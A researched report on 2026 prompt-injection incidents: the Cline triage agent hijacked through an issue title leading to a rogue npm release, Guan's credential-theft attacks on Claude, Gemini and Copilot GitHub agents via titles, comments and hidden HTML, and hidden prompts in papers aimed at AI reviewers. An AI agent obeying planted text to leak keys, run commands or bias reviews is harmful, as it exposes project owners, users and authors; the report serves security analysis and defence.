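At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and an added instruction that installed a second program, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. Cline compared the files and found that the assistant itself was unchanged. It published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated (no longer recommended) at 11:30, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory. The altered version was current for about eight hours.

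OpenClaw is a genuine open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on the computer where it is installed. Security companies disagreed about how dangerous its installation was. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* for StepSecurity, described it as a persistent backdoor because its background service survives restarts, and mentioned a serious flaw in older versions. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* for Endor Labs, found that the altered Cline release neither installed nor started that service, and compared the attack to a prank.

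Plate's assessment fits the release better, because the added instruction only installed the program and asked for the newest version, which should have included the fix for the flaw that Likhith mentions. Plate sees no need for affected users to change their passwords and keys. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recommends changing them, which is more cautious than the known contents of the package require.

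The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Likhith puts the downloads of version 2.3.0 at about 4,000, while neither Cline nor Khan gives a figure. The number is plausible, since Plate reports 418,545 downloads of the package over the 30 days to 17 February, or an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. But one build service can download a package many times, so Likhith's figure is not a count of victims. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) links to a blog post that counted the downloads as machines in its headline, and also as developers who had each received OpenClaw.

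StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release came from a personal account instead of Cline's usual automated process, and it lacked the usual signed record of the package's origin. Likhith does not say whether or when StepSecurity alerted Cline. The advisory credits Khan with reporting the release, and Rizwan does not explain how Cline learned of it. The clean version appeared almost eight hours after the automatic detection.

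### Whether the attacker used the triage agent

Cline has confirmed that whoever published version 2.3.0 used the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. How that person obtained the token is less certain. Rizwan explains how an attacker "could" have gone from the triage agent to the publishing credentials, but does not say that the intruder took that route.

| Step | Evidence | What remains open |
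|---|---|---|
| A stranger plants instructions | A public archive preserves an issue title from 28 January | Who the stranger was |
| The agent follows them | The same method worked in all of Khan's tests on a copy | Whether it worked on the real project that day |
| Altered files reach the nightly job | Unusual failures from 31 January to 3 February | Whether they began with the triage agent |
| Someone copies the tokens | The anonymous email of 10 February, and the later misuse | Who wrote the email and how they got the tokens |
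| Someone publishes version 2.3.0 | Cline's confirmation that the exposed token was used | Whether this was the person who planted the title |

Bargury (2026), who had reconstructed the Amazon Q attack, gives the issue title in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. The issue no longer exists on GitHub, but he recovered it from the same public archive. An account whose name imitated that of GitHub's own automation opened it on 28 January, closed it within about five minutes and changed the title to "user error", so a maintainer who looked at the list afterwards would have seen what looked like a harmless mistake.

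Khan did not publish his article until 12 days later, so the stranger had not learned the method from it. Cline had not made Khan's report public either. But Khan had tested the method on a copy of Cline's project, and he confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently. Bargury thinks the stranger found the method there. Khan told Bargury that the account was not his, and Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying that he "did NOT conduct overt testing on Cline's repository".

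Bargury claims "HIGH confidence" for the whole sequence, from the discovery of Khan's copy to the npm release. His published working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rate the discovery of the copy as "MEDIUM" and the link between the account and the npm release as "LOW", because no direct evidence connects them. They also raise the possibility that a third person obtained the stolen tokens. Bargury was working with an AI model, and an earlier draft in the notes rated the idea that Khan himself ran the account as medium, until Khan denied it. The lower ratings match the published evidence better than the report's single "HIGH".

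The anonymous email adds little evidence about the route. The writer named tokens that the nightly jobs held, but Khan's article had listed those tokens a day earlier, so someone who was bluffing could have named them too.

Cline removed the triage agent on 9 February, about half an hour after Khan's article appeared, so Snyk's account of someone exploiting "the same flaw" eight days after the article cannot be literally true. A reader would have had to use the agent within that half hour, and the nightly job would have had to run in that time too. If the tokens leaked through the agent, the theft almost certainly came before the article, and only the release came after it. AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* rightly says that the actor "reportedly" exploited the triage agent.

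The attacker probably needed both weaknesses. The agent leaked the token in late January or early February, and Cline's mistake on 9 February kept it usable until the release. Deleting the correct token would have prevented the release even after the theft.

Bargury suspects a bug hunter was responsible, partly because the same account had just been testing a New Relic project set up for people looking for security flaws. The harmless payload also supports this explanation. But Cline had not agreed to a test, and the release installed unwanted software on strangers' computers, so it was an attack in the wild regardless of motive.

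The official advisory rates the incident's severity as low, but Bargury says it is "as high as it gets". The low rating is fair for what version 2.3.0 did, but it does not reflect what the stolen credentials allowed, especially if the thief also had the marketplace tokens before Cline replaced them. Cline's editor extension had more than five million installations, and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline later checked every release in all its distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised version.

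### Why nobody stopped the release

No one reviewed the agent's input. Removing hidden comments would not have helped, since the instructions were in the title. Cline could have limited the agent to reports from people with write access, but the agent would then have ignored most of the reports it was there to sort.

Cline had chosen the agent's tools in advance, so nobody was asked to confirm individual actions. A person asked to confirm would have seen the agent request a helper program from an address that looked like Cline's own project, because GitHub can show code from someone's copy under the original project's address, as Snyk explains. Some people would have approved the request. Khan recommended a simpler protection, letting the agent read files and use a few GitHub functions but not run commands, which is enough for sorting bug reports.

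The nightly job reused cached components only if their label matched the project's current list of dependencies. But the label showed only what the components were supposed to be, so an intruder could put altered files under a correct label.

Cline found that every change to its main branch during the period came from team members or from reviewed outside contributions. Reviewing merges or reading all of Cline's source code would not have revealed anything malicious.

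Cline told Khan on 10 February that its official releases required a maintainer's approval, which had "helped reduce exposure". That approval was part of Cline's own release process, but npm accepted any upload made with a valid token, from any computer, so the person who published version 2.3.0 did not need it.

Cline already had a better way to publish, called trusted publishing. A project's automated release job proves its identity to npm with a short-lived credential, and npm attaches a signed record of the source code and the job to the package. Likhith reports that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used this method. That is probably too broad, because the nightly job still held an ordinary token when Khan examined it. Plate concludes from the package's public data that Cline had turned on trusted publishing without turning off the older token-based method, which npm's documentation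 recommends restricting once trusted publishing works.

Users could have noticed that version 2.3.0 lacked the signed record, but a normal installation did not require one. Plate adds that people can check this by hand only for the few packages they choose themselves, not for the hundreds of others that those packages install. StepSecurity sells a check that holds back new versions for two days, so it has an interest in recommending one, but a project that waited that long would not have installed version 2.3.0.

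### What Cline changed

Cline removed the triage agent instead of trying to make it resist planted instructions. Rizwan writes that any future automation will have read-only access and no ability to run commands. He compares the old arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands on Cline's build service.

The jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and has no long-lived npm tokens to steal. This change would have stopped the person who published version 2.3.0 from outside. With this change alone, an intruder who controlled the release job could still publish a package with a valid signed record, so removing the shared cache from these jobs is just as important.

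Khan had also advised Cline to publish its nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that could not modify the official package. Rizwan does not list this among the changes.

Cline now requires staff who replace a credential to test that the old one no longer works. It had needed such a test on 11 February, when it had Khan's warning and a stranger's claim that the tokens were still valid. At the time of its 24 February post-mortem, the company was still setting up a formal process for security reports, with response deadlines and someone monitoring the address Khan had written to in January.

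## AI agents in GitHub workflows, 2026

Cline removed its triage agent, but many other projects still run agents that read strangers' text. On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed that outsiders could make three widely used agents publish the credentials of the projects that ran them. In *Comment and Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) named the attack after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hijacked computers. In this attack the channel was GitHub, where the attacker both wrote the instructions and collected the stolen credentials, without needing a server.

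All three agents run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, where project owners set up workflows (lists of steps that run after an event such as a new issue). Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review examines pull requests for security flaws, Google's Gemini CLI Action handles routine work on issues and code, and GitHub's Copilot agent takes on an issue and proposes a change. Guan began with Claude, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

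| Agent | Text the outsider controlled | What started the agent | Where the credentials appeared | Did a person check the output first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Opening the pull request | A comment on the pull request, and the log of the run | No |
| Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and comments below it | Opening the issue or commenting on it | A public comment on the issue | No |
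| GitHub Copilot agent | The text of an issue, part of it hidden | A person assigning the issue to Copilot | A file in a new pull request | No |

These were demonstrations, and Guan reports no victims.

### Credentials presented as a security finding

Anthropic's tool copied the title of each pull request into Claude's instructions and let Claude run commands on a machine that held the project's credentials. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained commands. Claude ran them and reported the results as a security finding, which the tool posted as a comment. The comment contained the project's Anthropic API key and a GitHub access token.

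The README for Anthropic's Claude Code Security Reviewer lists credentials left in code among the faults the tool can detect. A maintainer used to such findings might have read the comment as a warning that the contributor had exposed a key.

The run's log contained the same output, so deleting the comment would have left a second copy. Guan adds that an attacker could use only the log, which few people read, and leave no trace in the discussion.

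### Nobody had to press a button

The Claude and Gemini workflows started automatically. Owners approved them once, at installation, and that approval covered every later run, no matter who triggered it. This was like the "Always Allow" setting in Claude Desktop, except that a stranger could choose when the agent ran and what it read.

Automatic starts also let an attacker try again without waiting for a maintainer to respond. In the Gemini test, the researchers opened an issue with instructions in its title, then added comments that pushed harder each time until Gemini posted its own API key in a public reply. They could read the result on the page.

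Success rates usually describe a single attempt, so they understate the risk from repeated attempts. At the 0.5% rate that Dziemian and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and 200 strange comments would attract attention, but an agent that answers every comment gives an attacker many more chances than one that a person starts occasionally. Guan gives no success rates for his tests.

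A GitHub default limits the Claude attack. Strangers normally propose changes from a fork (their own copy of a project), and unless the project changes the default, a workflow does not receive its secrets when a pull request comes from a fork. Guan acknowledges this but says some projects do grant such access, without estimating how many. Anthropic's sample configuration uses the ordinary trigger, so a project that copied it unchanged should not have exposed its key to a stranger's pull request. The protection would not have applied to a contributor who could work in the project directly.

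Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* omits this condition, reporting that opening a pull request is enough to activate an agent. That description fits issues better than pull requests. Issues do not come from forks, so the fork protection did not apply to the Gemini attack.

Anthropic recommends that projects require a maintainer's approval before workflows run on outside contributors' pull requests. With that setting, a maintainer would have had a good chance of stopping Guan's attack, because the commands were in the pull request's title.

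### An issue that a colleague hands to Copilot

The Copilot attack needed a person's help. According to GitHub, Copilot starts work only when someone with write access to the project asks it to, and it never receives comments from people without that access.

In the case Guan disclosed, an outsider filed an issue that vaguely asked for some debugging and hid the rest of the request in an HTML comment. The outsider could not start Copilot, but a maintainer who saw only the visible text assigned the issue to it. Copilot then received the hidden text as part of a job from someone it was meant to serve.

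Copilot followed the hidden instructions and opened a pull request containing a file with the credentials. The pull request did not display the hidden text either, so a maintainer who wondered about the file would have had to open the issue's source text or read Copilot's session log to find the explanation.

GitHub lists the person who assigned the work as co-author of Copilot's changes and signs the changes so that they appear as "Verified". The signature proves that Copilot made the changes and that nobody altered them afterwards, but it does not show who wrote the instructions. A reader of the project's history would have found the maintainer named as co-author of changes that followed a stranger's instructions.

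GitHub's blog post on its security principles for agents describes a malicious user who puts invisible instructions in an issue and a maintainer who assigns the issue to an agent without noticing them. GitHub says it tries to remove such text before the agent receives it.

It is unclear how Guan's comment got through. By 1 April 2026, two weeks before he published, GitHub stated in its documentation that Copilot does not receive text entered as an HTML comment. GitHub had resolved his report in March, so it may have added or repaired the filter after his test. The filter may also have existed at the time and missed his comment. Guan does not mention the filter and writes as if Copilot still read hidden comments. He advises projects to look for hidden text in issues they have already assigned to Copilot, which is sensible under either explanation.

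### Three protections that did not prevent the leak

GitHub had built three protections into the environment where Copilot runs. Environment filtering is meant to keep credentials away from the commands the agent executes. Secret scanning searches the agent's changes for credentials before they leave that environment, and a network firewall restricts the internet addresses the agent can contact. None of them prevented the leak of four credentials, including a GitHub token, through the file in the pull request.

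According to Guan, Claude and Gemini relied only on their training and the wording of their instructions for protection. GitHub had taken more care than the other two companies, but Copilot still leaked more credentials in the published tests than either of the other agents.

Secret scanning is a useful check on an agent's output because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Like GitLab's list of trusted websites, it can work after a planted instruction has taken effect. In the Claude and Gemini tests, the keys appeared unaltered, with their recognisable opening characters, so scanning each comment before posting would probably have stopped both leaks.

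The Copilot test was harder, and the scan let through a file full of credentials. Scanning therefore protects projects from accidents and from attackers who do not expect it, but not reliably from attackers who have prepared for it.

GitHub still scans Copilot's changes by default, with no paid security licence needed. It also requires a person to review and merge whatever Copilot proposes. Neither Copilot nor the person who asked for the pull request can approve it. These are good rules for keeping bad code out of a project. In a public project, however, the credentials would be exposed before the review could begin, as the private details were in the Pacman case.

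### Ratings, payments and silence

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic first rated it 9.3 out of 10 and asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens. After Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the rating to 9.4, in the "critical" range, and paid him $100 in November.

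Google paid $1,337. The Next Web calls the amount undisclosed, but Guan gives it in his article.

GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, calling the behaviour a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the environment to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the problem as "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions. The description is probably accurate but doesn't help users much. A maintainer who knew about an unresolved limitation of this kind might have been slower to assign a stranger's issue to Copilot.

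The payments are a poor guide to severity, since the smallest went to the flaw rated critical. The ratings don't measure harm either. Amazon gave a score of 5.1 to the planted code in its Q extension, although that code reached users, while Anthropic gave 9.4 to a flaw with no known victim.

Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic now warns in the README that people should use the action only on pull requests they trust. Guan says Anthropic updated its security documentation in response to his report, so people who installed the action earlier may never have seen the current warning.

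The Next Web reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Security scanners use these numbers to flag outdated versions, so they would not have alerted affected projects. Anthropic's sample configuration always fetches the newest version of the tool, so projects that copied it received later changes automatically. The projects at risk were those that had pinned the tool to a specific version. Many careful teams do this to avoid malicious releases such as the one from Cline, and they depend on advisories to learn when to update.

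The Next Web also writes that attackers are already exploiting vulnerabilities of this kind, but it names no attack on any of these three agents.

### Repairs and further discoveries

Anthropic's fix blocked one command that Claude had used to find the credentials. Guan objects that another common command produces the same result, and says the tool should have a short list of permitted commands instead of a list of forbidden ones. He told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that he had not tried a complete attack after the change, so his objection rests on how the tool works. It is still a strong objection, because a list of forbidden commands protects only against those its author thought of. Khan had given Cline similar advice.

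Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings to Gemini's standing instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged. The warnings may lower the attack's success rate, but they depend on the model to make the same distinction it had failed to make.

On 24 April, nine days after Guan's article, Google announced a more substantial change to Gemini CLI and the associated GitHub Action. Its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), concerns a separate flaw that let attackers get around the limits on an agent's tools. Google tightened those limits and the rules about which folders the agent trusts, particularly for automated runs, and warned that existing workflows might stop working. This change is closer to what Guan had asked for than the added warnings were.

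GitHub's plans for Actions, published in March, include secrets limited to particular uses and a firewall for outgoing connections, according to Techzine. Copilot can now start without a person, through "automations" that run on a schedule or in response to events. By default, these ignore events caused by people without write access, and the owner chooses which tools the agent may use. Owners can turn off the write-access restriction, and must do so if they want Copilot to sort bug reports from the public. GitHub warns that text from strangers could then become part of the prompt, and the choice of tools becomes the main protection.

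Other researchers soon found more flaws in the same family of products. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, published on 1 June, RyotaK (2026) of the security company GMO Flatt Security described a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Actions that could have let an attacker take over any project using the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's own. Four days later, Microsoft (2026) reported that the Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent read untrusted text on GitHub. This action is a general-purpose assistant, separate from the security reviewer that Guan tested.

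In August, the company Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. A stranger could start the attack by opening a single GitHub issue. The researchers found the flaws in the vendors' own projects, which ran the default settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. This suggests that careless configuration by users is not the only cause of leaks. All three vendors released mitigations.

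RyotaK also reports that, before he published, attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations he describes. His statement is better evidence of real attacks than The Next Web's general remark, and it fits what probably happened to Cline. It does not show that anyone used Guan's method.

### When the reviewer reads the text under review

Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes security reviews as a way to help developers catch vulnerabilities before they reach users. The reviews are a reasonable way to catch mistakes, such as a check that a colleague forgot to add to a form. The colleague has no interest in deceiving Claude, and the review may find something that a tired person would miss.

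A hostile contributor can exploit an AI reviewer because the reviewer must read text written by the person it is meant to check. Human reviewers read the same text and can also be misled, but they would not normally disclose the company's passwords because of a pull request's title. Guan compares prompt injection to phishing, in which an employee who must read outside messages acts on a false one. The problem persists because neither the employee nor the agent can do the job without reading strangers' text. Companies have learned to limit what one deceived employee can do, but Guan's reviewer had no comparable limit.

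An AI reviewer can do something harmful, such as revealing a key, or give the wrong verdict, as GitLab Duo did when hidden text led it to call a malicious change safe. Taking away the reviewer's commands and credentials largely prevents harmful actions but not wrong verdicts, because an attacker can still influence what the reviewer writes. A July 2026 finding called Ghostcommit also concerned the limits of AI code review.

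A second AI reviewer helps less than a second person would. By default, GitHub has Copilot code review check the Copilot agent's work. If the planted text reaches both, the attacker may have influenced both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A reviewer from another company adds some protection, because the same text does not always work on different models. Guan's tests suggest that this protection is limited, because one general approach worked on three companies' agents once he had adapted the wording.

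GitHub also checks Copilot's code with programs that follow fixed rules. CodeQL looks for known kinds of security flaws, and another check compares newly added components with a database of malicious and vulnerable packages. Persuasive text does not change these programs' results. They can miss things, as the secret scan did, but their mistakes have different causes from a model's, so they complement an AI reviewer better than a second AI reviewer would.

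Anthropic is honest in warning people to use its reviewer only on trusted pull requests, but this excludes the contributions that most need scrutiny. For outside contributors, it recommends requiring approval, so that a maintainer looks at the pull request first. The maintainer has to find any instructions aimed at Claude, including those that GitHub's normal display leaves out, before Claude can help with the rest.

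## Hidden prompts planted to catch unread AI text, 2025 to 2026

Some scientists have a chatbot write their peer reviews and submit them under their own names. In early 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review, to find reviewers who did this after agreeing not to. They found 795 such reviews by 506 people. No other disclosed case gives such good figures on people passing on injected text as their own work.

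ICML's organisers, who would receive the reviews, planted hidden text as a test, to elicit only two harmless phrases. In the same period, some authors hid text to get a chatbot to praise their papers, and the maintainer of a software library hid text to get AI agents to delete code.

### Two phrases in every paper

ICML received 24,661 papers for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Computer science conferences review full papers, and researchers often value a place at a leading conference as much as a journal article. In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it offered a conservative rule, which banned any use, and a permissive rule, which let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

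In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post of 18 March 2026, the organisers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describe the trap. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, where a human reader would not see it, telling any model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and copied the model's answer might therefore submit both phrases.

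When the reviews arrived, a program searched each one for its paper's two phrases. A person then checked every match to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer mentioning the instruction after noticing it. This check on output was unusually strong because the organisers knew exactly which words to look for, whereas the vendors in the earlier cases had to guess what a planted instruction might produce.

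According to Agarwal and colleagues, everyone under the conservative rule had chosen it or had said that either rule was acceptable. The 486 reviewers whom ICML recruited during the review period may be an exception. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML required these reviewers to follow the conservative rule. They presumably accepted it with the invitation, but nobody asked which rule they preferred.

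### Why the organisers chose the phrases at random

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, one of the four researchers, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. A conference could instead look for words that AI models favour, but a reviewer who happens to write that way would face repeated accusations. A random draw avoids this problem because it cannot influence the habits of a reviewer who doesn't know about it.

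Rao and colleagues tested several kinds of planted text, including rare technical terms and made-up citations. When the instruction was in white text at the end of the PDF, the made-up citations appeared in 98.6% of reviews, averaged over models of the time such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them. *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, a shorter account by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, reports no false alarms when the detection was run on 38,050 human-written reviews from another conference.

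False accusations are harder to avoid when testing many reviews. A test with a false accusation rate of one in 10,000 would produce about five false accusations across 53,000 reviews. The researchers therefore limited the chance of even one false accusation in the whole collection.

### How likely a false accusation was

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If an innocent reviewer used exactly two phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they were the two drawn for that paper would be one in 14.4 billion. Kim and colleagues put the number of reviews under the conservative rule at roughly 53,000. If each contained two dictionary phrases, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 270,000.

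That figure is too optimistic if the dictionary includes expressions that reviewers use anyway, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of phrases. A review with eight dictionary phrases contains 28 pairs, and one with 50 contains 1,225. Any of those pairs could be the one drawn for the paper.

On 26 March the organisers added their own estimate, a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any review under the conservative rule. If they used Rao and colleagues' formula, this corresponds to an average of about 27 pairs per review, or roughly eight dictionary phrases in each. The risk is then 27 times higher than in the simple calculation, but still very small. Even with 50 phrases in every review, the chance of a false match would be less than half a percent.

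The calculation covers only coincidental matches. The manual check was meant to catch the other obvious error, flagging a reviewer who had quoted the hidden text. A flagged review therefore almost certainly contains text from a model that had read the PDF, though the reviewer may also have written much of it.

### How many of the 506 lost a paper

Each paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated reciprocal reviewer, a qualified person who reviews other papers in return (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). If a paper's reciprocal reviewer submitted a flagged review, the organisers rejected that paper without considering its merits. They rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions.

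Accounts differ on how many reviewers these papers belonged to. Agarwal and colleagues first attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, but corrected their post on 26 March. Of the 506 reviewers they had flagged, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the other 108 had no reciprocal reviewing duty tied to a paper still under consideration. Kim and colleagues also give 398. The correct figure is 506 for all flagged reviewers and 398 for those whose flagged reviews led to a paper's rejection.

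The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. About a tenth of the people flagged, 51 in all, had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. The organisers removed these people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews. Some papers then needed new reviewers, which created extra work for people who had followed the rules.

ICML rejected papers whose authors had used AI to review other people's work. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* opens by saying that "the authors used AI", which sounds as if AI had written the papers. The trap caught 398 reciprocal reviewers, about 0.5% of the conference's 76,159 authors. Semafor puts the figure at about 2% of authors, but 2% is the share of papers.

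*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical essay about the episode, describes an even broader penalty, in which ICML rejected every paper that a caught reviewer had co-authored. ICML's rules would have allowed this, since its *Peer-review Ethics* warns reviewers that breaking the policy on language models can lead to the rejection of all their submissions. But Agarwal and colleagues describe rejecting only the papers for which the person was the reciprocal reviewer. Even this narrower penalty affected co-authors who had not broken any rule.

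### Why 1% is a lower bound

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 flagged reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes tens of thousands written under the permissive rule, which the organisers did not enforce with the trap. The share was 1.5% among the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the conservative rule. About 63% of ICML's reviewers worked under that rule, and roughly one in 22 of them (about 4.5%) submitted at least one flagged review.

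The hidden prompts missed some copied reviews because models did not always follow them. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If the real rate was 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 990 reviews in which a reviewer pasted a model's answer unchanged, or 1.9% of all reviews under the conservative rule.

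No such correction is possible for reviewers who took more care. They could remove the instruction from the PDF, or rewrite the model's answer and lose a planted phrase in the process. They also had time to learn about the method, which was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues concede that it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a version for teachers, who can hide an instruction in a take-home assignment, and notes the same limit. A student who retypes the question never gives the chatbot the hidden text, so an answer without the watermark does not prove that the student wrote it.

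Kim and colleagues also estimated AI use at ICML with an anonymous survey and with Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Measure | Conservative rule (no AI) | Permissive rule (limited AI) | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | Text from a model that had read the PDF |
| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% | Any use, including polishing |
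| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% | Text that looks partly or wholly AI-generated |

ICML did not invite the reviewers it had already caught to take the survey, so the 165 out of 732 who admitted breaking the conservative rule had all gone undetected. Respondents were volunteers, and reviewers with top ratings were overrepresented among them, so the true share could be higher or lower.

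Pangram's figure is a less reliable measure of cheating. Kim and colleagues cite research on five detectors, which often classed human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. ICML did not use such detectors to punish anyone. The hidden prompts identified far fewer people, but the organisers could defend each accusation.

Under the permissive rule, the test flagged nearly 1,000 of 34,000 reviews (about 2.9%), and the organisers took no action. These reviewers were allowed to upload the paper to a chatbot and then ask it to polish their draft, which could add the planted phrases to the review. The lower rate under the conservative rule suggests that the ban had some effect, but reviewers had some choice of rule, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

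None of these measures shows how many reviewers submitted text they had not read. Rao and colleagues wanted the planted phrases to be inconspicuous so reviewers would not delete them. A reviewer could read the whole answer, agree with it and still miss the phrases. Of the survey respondents who had used a model, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, although people tend to overstate their care when asked. The 51 reviewers with more than half their reviews flagged are the most likely to have approved text carelessly.

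The effect on papers is also unclear. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. In a randomised trial at the same conference, Kim and colleagues found that acceptance rates were nearly the same under the conservative rule (27.0%) and the permissive rule (26.5%). Many reviewers broke the rules being compared, so the trial cannot show whether reviews copied from a chatbot lead to worse decisions.

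### The NeurIPS version and the paper Auer rejected

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading machine learning conference, used hidden prompts for its December 2026 meeting. It forbids reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because the papers are confidential, but lets them use chatbots for background research. Shah told The Transmitter that he had shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS organisers (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). The article mistakenly describes NeurIPS as a neuroscience conference.

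Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. In the first paper he found instructions to an AI reviewer, assumed the authors had planted them, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading other reviewers' posts about them on Reddit.

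Auer's mistake was reasonable, because authors had been hiding instructions in papers since at least the previous year and ICML treats this as misconduct. A reviewer who finds such text cannot easily tell who wrote it. Organisers who plant it without warning put innocent authors at risk, and the reviewers most likely to make the mistake are those who check papers closely enough to find it.

Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason, but no one has documented a case. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it tells reviewers who ask about the prompts not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help when a reviewer never asks. A general notice that the organisers had marked every paper would have protected authors better, though it would also have warned the reviewers the prompts were meant to catch. ICML caught 506 reviewers with a method that was already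 public, which suggests that the prompts may still work well enough after such a warning.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. If "the same" means that the phrases were identical, NeurIPS gave up the protection of drawing phrases at random. The Transmitter quotes two of the phrases, "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", and a person could easily write the second. However, Atito may have meant only that the instruction was worded the same, with different phrases in each paper. The committee declined to discuss details because that would make the trap less effective.

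The wider dispute is about trust. Auer wrote that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Shah reported "overwhelming support" for ICML's trap among researchers, who he said were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without any effort. Shah helped design the trap, so he is not a neutral judge of its popularity, but some respondents to the ICML survey also praised it. Several of them considered it already obsolete, because reviewers and newer models could get around it. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, which calls the operation a "sting", predicts that reviewers will scan papers for hidden text before uploading them.

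NeurIPS is also testing a more open approach, in which some reviewers can consult a language model through the conference's own reviewing site (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference can then control which model sees the confidential papers, and reviewers have less reason to use a private chatbot. Reviewers short of time may still want the model to write the whole review, and many ICML respondents blamed their rule-breaking on workload.

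### Authors who planted prompts for a good review

In 2025, journalists and researchers noticed that authors had used the same technique to influence reviews, hiding text in their papers that told AI reviewers to be positive. *Nature* found 18 such preprints (papers posted online before or alongside formal review), according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*. The computer scientist Nil Mamano counts at least 17 in Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025).

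Both counts probably miss many cases. Mamano explains that the 17 were found because the authors had also uploaded their papers' source files to a public site, where anyone could read the hidden lines. Hidden text in a paper sent only as a PDF to a conference would have gone unnoticed unless the conference or a reviewer looked for it.

Mamano interviewed one author who had used such a prompt. The author believed that a chatbot had written a review that contributed to an earlier paper's rejection, and that the editors had done nothing about it. When a conference rejected a later submission because of the hidden prompt, the author compared the prompt to hot sauce put in one's own lunch to catch a colleague who steals food, which has no effect if nobody breaks the rules.

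The hot sauce comparison is weak because the sauce only punishes the thief, while a hidden request for praise also rewards the author. ICML's comparison to bribery is closer, since offering a reviewer a bribe is misconduct even though the reviewer should refuse it. According to Mamano, ICML accepts hidden prompts that only detect AI use. The author he interviewed later saw the appeal of a harmless prompt but worried that a reviewer who noticed it could work around it.

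ICML's penalties for authors could be harsher than those it imposed on reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues warn in their post on the 2026 rules that a planted prompt in one paper can lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors, including senior researchers who did not know about the prompt.

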